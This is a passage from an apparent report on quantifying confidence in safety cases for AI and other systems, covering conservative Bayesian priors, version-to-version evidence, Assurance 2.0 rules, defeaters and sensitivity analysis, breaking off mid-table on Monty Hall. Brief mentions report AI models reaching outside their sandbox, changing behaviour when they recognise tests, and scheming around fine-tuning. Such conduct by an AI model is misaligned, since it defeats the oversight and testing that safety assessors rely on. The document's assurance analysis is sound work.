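All of these calculations need a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with that part.

The method grew partly out of a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could justify a stronger claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based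 Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that being fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 justified treating 1 in 1,000 as certain. They set out to find when this inference is valid.

Suppose that an expert will say only that q is at most y with probability 1 − x. Bishop and colleagues proved that the prior with the highest chance of failure on the next run has just two points. It puts probability 1 − x on y itself and probability x on one worse value, z. Before any testing, z is 1, meaning that the system always fails, and the chance of failure on the next run is:

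x + y − xy

This is very strict. To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000. But a system that always fails can't pass even one test, so after n clean runs the worst z is lower. To find it, let A = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n, the probability that the failure rate is y and the system passes all n runs, and let B = x(1 − z)^n, the same probability for z. The worst z is the value that maximises the chance of failure on the next run:

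(yA + zB) / (A + B)

If the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the chance of failure on the next run is about 1 in 95 before testing and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 runs without a failure. Further clean runs never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the expert said nothing about lower rates.

Safety cases more often need confidence in a limit, such as the 1 in 1,000 of the worked example. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved the equivalent theorem for that. Let the assessor have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a target stricter than the limit p. The worst prior puts θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p. After n clean runs, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's belief is:

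θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

In the worked example, p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 1,000. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in that target (θ) ends with 96% confidence in the claim. Starting from 50% gives 71%, and starting from 10% gives 21%. These results differ only because θ differs. The 1,000 clean runs have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in each case, because a model just above the limit would often pass them too.

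Worst-case priors can require less evidence than standard methods or more, depending on how confident assessors are at the start. Zhao and colleagues ask how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. A well-known RAND study put this at 275 million miles. With a worst-case prior, the distance falls to 69 million miles if assessors start with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, but rises to 476 million if they start with 10% confidence.

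The uniform prior is far from cautious, even though it gives the claim in the worked example only a 0.1% chance at the start. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a more general theorem and use it to test this. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs make it 99% probable that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate and used the worst prior consistent with them, which raised the number of clean runs needed to between 39,000 and 47,000. A uniform prior spreads most of its probability over very high failure rates, which a few clean runs rule out. The worst prior concentrates it on a failure rate just high enough to matter but low enough that the system could still pass a long test.

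### Where the method breaks down

Conservative inference requires the assessor to justify θ, and the evidence for θ comes largely from earlier systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Answering that requires a reference class, so the original problem remains, though it is smaller and easier to see.

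Testing can't raise an assessor's confidence in a claim if they have no prior belief stronger than the claim itself. If they can defend only 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the good and bad cases at almost the same rate, so confidence stays at 90% however much testing is done.

A single failure can sharply reduce confidence. Suppose the new model fails once in its 1,000 runs and the true failure rate could be as low as one in a million. With θ at 90%, the worst-case confidence falls from 96% to about 2%, compared with 63% to 26% under a uniform prior. Under the worst prior, a good model is now expected to be nearly perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that the model is bad. An assessor who thinks this is too harsh has to justify believing that good models occasionally fail.

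The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the most pessimistic for confidence in a limit on the failure rate can give falsely optimistic answers to other questions, such as the chance of failure on the next run. A developer therefore can't use one pessimistic prior throughout a safety case.

Even a careful assessor may be wrong about θ. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough and costly assessments went badly wrong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2023) argues that operating experience gradually limits the damage from such mistakes. Even if a system is among the 10% that don't meet their target, a long safe record means it can't be very bad. This supports releasing AI models in stages, as long as people can survive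 the first failure. It doesn't reassure us about a catastrophe, because the risk per run is highest at the start.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts a record of past use only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but say it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence.

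Zhao and colleagues count data from earlier systems without choosing an arbitrary weight. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst prior now has three points: with probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit; with probability 1 − θ, both just miss it; otherwise, both exactly meet the target.

The worked example has 10,000 clean runs of the old model, 1,000 of the new one, and 90% confidence that the old model met the target of 1 in 10,000. If φ is 100%, the old runs count in full and the resulting confidence is above 99.99%. It is about 99% if φ is 99%, 94% if φ is 95%, and 76% if φ is 80%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the succession from one model to the next, and more testing of the old model cannot remove it.

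Too much old data can even lower confidence. If φ stays at 99% and the old model's clean runs increase to 50,000, confidence drops to 60%. At 100,000 runs, it is about 1%. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly have failed within 100,000, so the old model was probably nearly perfect. Under the worst prior, an old model is nearly perfect only if its successor is bad.

Salako and colleagues find this effect in all their worst-case priors for two versions. The result is useful because it shows that the assessor has not said how the successor of a superb model is likely to turn out, which is a real gap for AI. It is not a reason to conclude that a model is dangerous because its predecessor was superb.

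A developer's track record provides only weak support for a high φ. Suppose that each of a developer's last ten models was no worse than the one before. Starting from a uniform prior, this supports a φ of 11/12, or about 92%, which gives a worst-case confidence of 90% in the example. To support a φ of 99%, the developer would need 98 successes in a row.

### The Nimrod's flying record

The RAF's Nimrod shows the danger of relying on a good record without asking what it covers. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod in 2006, found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. So they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards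 open and another 30% unclassified.

The inquiry concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct after the aircraft refuelled in flight. It traced the danger to three design decisions: the original duct in about 1969, an additional cooling system that used hot air in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The 30-year record therefore covered several configurations of the Nimrod, and its early years couldn't show how safe the aircraft was with equipment added later.

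A proper analysis of how fuel might meet a hot surface could have revealed the problem without any accident data. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The flying record was evidence that fires were rare, but people used it as a reason not to look for their causes.

### When a new AI model is too different

If developers had to discard every earlier record, they would need a great deal of new testing. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 4,602 runs without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 4.6 million. Tests of serious misuse or sabotage can be slow and may need human experts to judge them, so developers often can't run that many.

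Sometimes a developer can also show that the old record applies. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system fails only when the old one would also have failed, so its failure rate can't be higher, whatever the old rate was. An AI developer who adds a filter to an unchanged model can make a similar argument. Some doubt remains because an addition occasionally causes new failures, as one did on the Nimrod.

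Earlier records are harder to apply to a newly trained model. Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, so pooling their records would have produced badly wrong estimates for both. How models respond to tests can change just as quickly, as it did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so a clean record from an old model may not measure the same thing as one from a new model.

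McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, apply a similar objection to safety engineering in general. Many standards prescribe a fixed amount of checking for each level of risk and rely on past experience to show that this is enough. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid such schemes because technology now changes too fast for past experience to validate them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that nobody understands in detail how large models work, so assurance has to depend on testing from the outside, which gives very low confidence. Without that understanding, developers also lack the kind of engineering argument that lets a model's record carry over when a filter is added to an unchanged model.

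How much an earlier model's clean record should raise confidence in a new model depends mostly on why the record was clean. If the earlier model never helped anyone build a weapon because it didn't know how, its record is almost no evidence about a successor that does know, even if the same company trained both in the same way. If the earlier model had the knowledge and reliably refused, the record deserves some weight, provided that the new model's refusals come from similar training and its users have no better ways around them. Similar size or a shared developer is much easier to check, but is a poor substitute for knowing why the record was clean.

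Old failures should usually count for longer than old successes. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by the software researchers Bev Littlewood and David Wright on what to do after a program fails a test and its engineers fix the fault. Keeping the failure and the earlier successes on record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more cautious than starting again with a blank record. Similarly, a developer who says that new training removed an old problem should have to show that it did before dropping the old failures from the record.

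### Rating the knowledge behind a probability

Two assessors can both put φ at 95% even if one has studied dozens of similar upgrades and the other is guessing. In 2009, the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed that analysts should report a probability and also rate the knowledge behind it. They call the knowledge strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the processes are understood well enough to predict. They call it weak if the assumptions are drastic simplifications or any of the other conditions clearly fails.

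A good probability already includes all this uncertainty for a single decision, as a strict Bayesian might point out. But the probability alone doesn't show how easily new information could change it, while the rating gives a rough indication. The rating doesn't show how far to lower a weakly supported 95%, so it works best alongside a worst-case calculation of what happens if the 95% is really 80%.

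By these standards, a generator failure rate estimated from industry data usually rests on strong knowledge, but the probability that the next frontier model will be no worse than the last rests on weak knowledge. There are few earlier models to compare, and nobody can reliably predict what a new training run will produce.

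## From separate pieces of evidence to confidence in the top claim

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, each with its own evidence and background assumptions, but a board deciding whether to approve a release mainly wants to know about the top claim. Somebody therefore has to combine the separate judgements, and small doubts add up quickly. If an argument needs 100 independent things to be true and each is 99% probable, the chance that they are all true is about 37%.

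### When evidence counts as true

A valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, but a test result can only make a claim more or less probable. Assurance 2.0 therefore uses a threshold. Assessors weigh each item of evidence with the help of confirmation measures, and if the evidence is strong enough, they treat the claim it supports as true in the rest of the argument. Otherwise, that claim and every claim that depends on it remain unsupported.

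Every step above the evidence should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Barrett and colleagues recommend using only two rules of inference. One combines several claims into the claim that all of them are true. The other, modus ponens, goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Reviewers are unlikely to misapply rules this simple, so they can concentrate on whether the premises are true.

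Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be, presumably because that depends on the stakes. Any threshold discards information, since a claim that barely passes and one that is almost certain are both treated as true. If 50 independent claims each just pass a 95% threshold, the argument counts as sound, but the chance that all 50 are true is about 8%.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore uses probabilities only in the last of three layers of assessment. Assessors first check the logic, then search for reasons to doubt the argument, and finally estimate how much uncertainty remains. A high probability can't make up for failing either of the earlier checks.

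### Side-claims and defeaters

Barrett and colleagues took the cyber template's promise to monitor for new kinds of attack and expanded it into a small argument with invented details. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
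- They take the model offline within one day of finding that the top claim is no longer true.

The times add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the conclusion depends on a side-claim that none does. Each sub-claim also has its own side-claim. For example, the evidence that staff can take the model offline in a day is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions.

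Much of the background evidence enters an argument through side-claims. In the same example, the developer notes that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection, and concludes that an AI-enabled attack won't either. The side-claim has to justify using past attacks to predict the losses from an AI-enabled one, which is the reference class problem again.

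A defeater can weaken an argument from such a record in three ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a realistic exercise in which an AI-enabled attack causes $3 billion of damage in four days. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. For example, the record may be incomplete because victims conceal their largest losses. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, a complete and accurate record may come from a time when attackers had no capable AI to help them. Background evidence is especially vulnerable to undercutting because the world can change while the record stays accurate, so a developer who checks only the record's accuracy will miss the problem.

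While a defeater is open, the claim it attacks and every claim above it are unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. In the example, one defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Another successful drill would do little to refute it, because a drill doesn't cost the company any revenue. Showing that someone with no commercial stake can order the shutdown would help more.

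People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing opponents to look for flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.

Some doubts are very hard to resolve this way. For example, if monitoring might miss new attacks, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that there is enough resilience to withstand them. They also propose a separate category, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that the developer can't control.

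They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. This seems to depend on what the assessor had already allowed for. If a 90% estimate already included the chance that the drill was unrepresentative, ruling that out should raise the estimate. If nobody had thought of the problem, discovering it should have lowered the estimate, and refuting it only returns the estimate to 90%.

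### Adding up the doubts

The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for calculating confidence in a claim that needs several others to be true. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower limit:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about everything it needs)

The product rule gives a single figure:

confidence in the claim = product of the confidences in everything it needs

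The seven-day argument has seven components: three judgements about how well the evidence supports a sub-claim, the three side-claims that go with them, and the side-claim about delays. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence in the main claim and has the same confidence, p, in every component. The two rules give:

- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 99.29%
- Product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

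Barrett and colleagues conclude that the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component, which they expect to be extremely difficult. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that managers would take a profitable model offline within a day. These seven components are also only a fragment of one branch of a safety case. With 100 components, the developer would need 99.95% confidence in each. To reduce doubt about the top claim to 0.1% with only the seven, it would need about 99.99% confidence in each.

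The rules give similar answers when confidence is high but not when it is low. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative figures, confidence in the three sub-claims was 48%, 81% and 56%. The product rule then gives about 20% for the main claim. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives only a trivial lower limit of zero.

Both rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who writes down a hidden assumption adds a component, which lowers the calculated confidence even though the system hasn't changed. The lower figure better reflects the uncertainty, because leaving the assumption out amounted to treating it as certain. But a regulator who compared only the two figures from different developers would favour the developer who had written down fewer assumptions.

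### When claims share background evidence

The product rule assumes that the components are independent. In the seven-day argument they probably aren't, because all three steps may depend on the same budget and people. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need independence, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly describe it as the rule for correlated claims. Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they say that it assumes independence.

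An invented example shows what sharing does. Suppose all three sub-claims depend on the assumption that managers will put safety ahead of revenue, which is 95% probable. If it is true, each sub-claim has a 99% chance of being true. If it is false, each has a 20% chance. The sub-claims are otherwise independent. Each one taken alone is then about 95% probable:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505

The product rule gives 0.9505³, or 86%, for all three. The correct figure is higher:

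0.95 × 0.99³ + 0.05 × 0.20³ = 0.922

The product rule understates confidence in the top claim here because the failures are correlated. Almost nothing goes wrong if managers put safety first, but several things tend to go wrong together if they don't.

Clustering has the opposite effect on backups. Suppose the developer has two safeguards, either of which would be enough, and both depend on managers in the same way. Both fail 3.2% of the time, which is 13 times as often as if they were independent (about 0.25%). Shared background evidence is therefore most dangerous where a safety case relies on several layers of protection.

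It is also easy to leave out the shared assumption. If the experts on each sub-claim assume that managers will put safety first, they will all say 99%, and the product rule will give 97%, which doesn't account for the 5% chance that the assumption is false.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, make this kind of dependence explicit. They treat the context of a safety case as a set of axioms and calculate belief in the conclusion given those axioms and the evidence. If the developer isn't certain of an axiom A, a further step gives a lower limit that doesn't take it for granted:

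P(C | E, K) ≥ P(C | A, E, K) × P(A | E, K)

In the example this is 97% × 95%, or about 92%, which is almost exactly the correct figure.

The chance that an argument is wrong can matter more than the risk it was written to estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the developer is 92% confident in an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the chance would be 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

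### Estimates from a panel of language models

All of these calculations need probabilities for the individual claims, and experts often disagree about those probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a panel of language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

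The panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each playing one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a regulatory policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. This weighting also favors a copy that ignores good arguments, because its answers change little.

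The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had yes-or-no answers. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and the questions all appeared after 1 December that year. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. It also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

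Good calibration isn't enough, however. If 40% of events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will happen. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which may explain some of its advantage.

The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being upheld, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, a 19% chance. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each answer was between 4 and 7 points.

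The Metaculus test doesn't validate these figures, because a forecasting question has a definite answer by a certain date, unlike a claim such as "developers have an incentive not to shut a model down". The copies also share all their training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. A stronger model would probably forecast better, but 50 copies of it would still share its blind spots. The researchers think a mixed panel of people and models would be better.

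### The 2025 revision of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. Both rules give very low confidence figures for large arguments, and those figures hardly depend on the argument's structure. Under the new method, the assessor considers how the sub-claims remove reasons to doubt the main claim, and chooses a rule on that basis. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

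| How the sub-claims are related | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate situation | Average | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Highest single confidence | 90% |
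| Independent reasons for the same claim | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The chain uses probabilities of 89% and 95% for the second and third sub-claims, given that the earlier ones are true. All other inputs are the same in every case, but the results range from 55% to 99.7%. How the claims are related can therefore matter more than the confidence in each one, and people usually have to judge that relationship from background knowledge because testing the system won't settle it.

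The new rules need care, because multiplying by confidence in a side-claim makes sense only if the argument fails without it. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. They multiply this by their 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse, which gives just under 90%. But testing alone gave 95%, so adding a good second analysis appears to weaken the case. Even if the two methods overlap completely, testing still gives 95% confidence. Allowing for both possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

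Averaging confidence across sub-claims works when they cover alternative situations, only one of which will arise. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% for situations that account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk give a weighted average of 90.5%. But an AI developer usually has to show that it has several threats under control at the same time. If the same three confidences applied to independent threats, the chance that all three were under control would be only 68%.

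The revision doesn't make the seven-day argument any easier. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated it and found that each step depends on the success of the one before. The original sub-claims already had this conditional form, so the product rule is exactly right for them, and each component still needs about 99.3% confidence. A second way of stopping the model would help more than a new formula. If two independent ways each had an 80% chance of working, at least one would work 96% of the time.

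For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects and a table of conditional probabilities for each item. The example about managers is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from one assumption to three sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is about software testing, where the result depends on the software and the test oracle, and both depend on the specification. With made-up figures, incorrect software passes the tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, the figure drops to 13%.

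An ordinary safety case doesn't record these dependencies, so an analyst has to draw the network by hand. The tables also grow quickly. An item that depends on ten yes-or-no factors can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign 60% to "safe", 10% to "unsafe" and 30% to "either". The belief that the system is safe is then 60%, and its plausibility, an upper limit that includes the uncommitted 30%, is 90%. This separates ignorance from evidence of danger, which a single probability doesn't do. But researchers have proposed many rules for combining evidence from different sources and haven't agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the theory for Assurance 2.0 because methods based on it use one calculation to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is.

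### Sensitivity analysis

Even rough numbers can show which background assumptions matter most. A sensitivity analysis has five steps:

1. List the background items and mark every claim that depends on each one.
2. Calculate confidence in the top claim with the best estimates.
3. Change one item to a pessimistic but plausible value, and adjust every claim that depends on it.
4. Recalculate confidence in the top claim, then restore the original value.
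5. Repeat this for each item and rank the items by how much they change the result.

If we give the seven-day argument new invented figures of 95% for detection, 98% for revising the safety case, 96% for taking the model offline, and 97% for no delays between steps, multiplying them gives 87%.

| Assumption in doubt | What changes | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Managers will accept the cost of a shutdown | Revision and removal both fall to 80% | 59% |
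| Threat intelligence is complete | Detection falls to 75% | 68% |
| The steps follow without delay | The side-claim falls to 85% | 76% |

The assumption about managers matters most because it affects two steps. An analyst who changed only one claim at a time would get 71% for revision and 72% for removal. Threat intelligence would then look like the biggest problem, and the analyst would mistakenly investigate it before the assumption about managers.

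Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, developed a way to find such links. They had seen an instance where engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it. A safety case is normally drawn as a tree, with nothing to connect evidence on different branches, so Hobbs and colleagues label each piece of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it, what equipment they used, and when.

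They tried this on an artificial safety case for a train control system, with 105 nodes. Their program flagged an approver, Jane Green, who had signed off a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. It then searched for her other approvals and found that she had approved almost all of the verification reports. Casting doubt on all of them reduced confidence in the top claim by 68%. An AI developer could similarly label its test results with the automated grader, the team that prompted the model, and any assumption about whether the model recognised the test.

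Hobbs and colleagues admit that people can evade such checks. For example, an approver can wait two days and then sign a report without reading it.

The ranking depends on how far the analyst moves each item, so the analyst should justify each range. Moving everything by 10 points would treat a well-studied failure rate and a guess about managers as equally uncertain. Changing one item at a time also misses cases where losing either of two assumptions would be harmless but losing both would be disastrous. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to decide what to investigate first by considering how likely each doubt is to be upheld, how much work it would take to resolve, and how much it would affect the top claim.

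Sensitivity analysis can be useful even when the overall figure is unreliable. Under the product rule, lowering detection from 95% to 75% cuts confidence in the main claim by 21%, whatever the other figures are. A bad estimate elsewhere would change the 87% but not the ranking. Hobbs and colleagues likewise rely on ratios and treat the confidence levels in a safety case only as starting points.

### Implausible results and the reply to them

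Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. They changed some details in the inventors' published examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods and had no suitable worked example for the other three.

One problem was that good evidence could hide bad evidence. In an argument about 21 hazards, making the evidence on one hazard strongly unfavourable lowered the calculated support for safety only from 0.80 to 0.77. Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard then lowered it to 0.08, although neither the system nor what was known about it had changed.

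Another method gave almost no weight to the crucial background assumption that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering the assessor's confidence in that assumption from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because assessors check the logic first and would reject an argument with one very weak claim before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so in the last example the result would fall almost to zero.

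This answers the example about the hazard list, but only partly answers the one about hidden evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their calculations aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many, so they rely on a person to catch it. They also discuss averaging confidence in two claims, one at 95% and one at 50%, which gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is reasonable for test campaigns, but a developer can divide a list of threats in many ways, and some divisions will look better than others.

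Nešić and colleagues propose another method, which counts only the case where every premise is true, so strong premises can't compensate for a false one. They report that it gives the expected results on Graydon and Holloway's examples, though they decided for themselves what results to expect. When the premises are independent given the evidence, their formula is essentially the product rule with extra terms for the reasoning, so it also gives low figures for large arguments.

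Neither reply provides the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted to know whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. They point out that repeatability alone isn't enough, because a method that always gave "medium" would be repeatable. For the same reason, the steady answers from the panel of language models aren't enough.

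Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite structured interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was favourable. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

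Effort is another common objection. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that assessing an argument with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours with Certus (their own method, which uses verbal levels of belief), 14 hours with a Bayesian network and 26 hours with a Dempster-Shafer method. They didn't estimate the time for Assurance 2.0.

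These figures come from a model of the work, and Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. The argument has 132 pieces of evidence, so judging them takes 11 of the 14 hours for the Bayesian network. Five minutes is far too little to work out how often an unsafe model would have passed a particular test. If each judgement took an hour, the total would be about 135 hours, or between three and four weeks of work for one person. That is still little work for a decision about releasing a frontier model. So the stronger objection to these methods is that nobody has shown that their results are accurate.

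## What changes when the evidence has been selected

A reviewer sees a test result because somebody ran the test and decided to report it. The calculations so far have ignored that decision. If the decision depended on the result, a likelihood ratio calculated for the result alone is wrong, and can be off by a factor of thousands.

### The principle of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the principle of total evidence in 1950. As Schurz states it, anyone estimating the probability of a hypothesis should condition on all the relevant evidence they have. So a reviewer who has read ten test results shouldn't base their confidence on only the three they like best.

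Hempel (1967) also accepted the principle, but he treated the question of whether one piece of evidence supports a hypothesis separately. He thought people answering that question should disregard everything else they knew, and this was his answer to Good's example of the black crow. This policy keeps the definition of support simple, but a reviewer has to reach a verdict on a real model and always knows something else about it.

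In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse's chance of winning might be 60% given its jockey, and 40% given its jockey and its recent form. Each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so it isn't obvious why someone placing a bet should use the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds early answers in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The best-known answer is Good's 1967 proof that someone who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing.

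Let f(j, k) be the part of the expected value of action j that comes from cases where the evidence turns out as k. Someone who ignores the evidence has to pick one action for all cases. Someone who looks can pick the best action for each outcome, so:

sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ] ≥ max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ]

The left side, the value of looking, can't be smaller than the right, because a person who looks can still choose the same action every time.

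Suppose that for a regulator, approving a safe model is worth 1 unit, approving an unsafe one is worth −9, and refusing is worth 0. The regulator should approve only if the model is more than 90% likely to be safe, so if that probability is 80%, it refuses and gets 0. If it first sees the result of a test that safe models pass with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.30, it approves after a pass and refuses after a failure. Safe models that pass contribute 0.80 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.76, and unsafe models that pass subtract 0.20 × 0.30 × 9 = 0.54, so the test is worth 0.22 units on average.

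Good extended the argument to evidence that people already hold. Looking something up in your own records is also an observation, so if it takes no time or other resources, you should keep looking until you have used all the evidence in them.

On the standard Bayesian view, which Wheeler describes as lore, apparent exceptions to Good's result are cases where learning has a hidden downside. In a safety case the downsides are easy to see. A developer may hold more test transcripts than anyone can read, possibly millions, and some details could help attackers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, tell developers to leave such details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party.

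Every safety case leaves evidence out, so its reader needs to know the selection rule, which is the procedure for choosing which tests the developer ran and which results it reported. The reader learns both that the model passed a test and that a developer following this rule reported the pass.

### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall problem shows how much the rule can matter. A game show contestant must choose one of three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

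The answer depends on how the host decides which door to open. The table compares three hosts. Its middle columns give the chance that each host opens door 3 and reveals a goat when the car is behind door 1 and when it is behind door 2.

| The host's procedure | Car behind 1 | Car behind 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat behind an unpicked door, tossing a coin if both have goats | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
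| Opens one of the two unpicked doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
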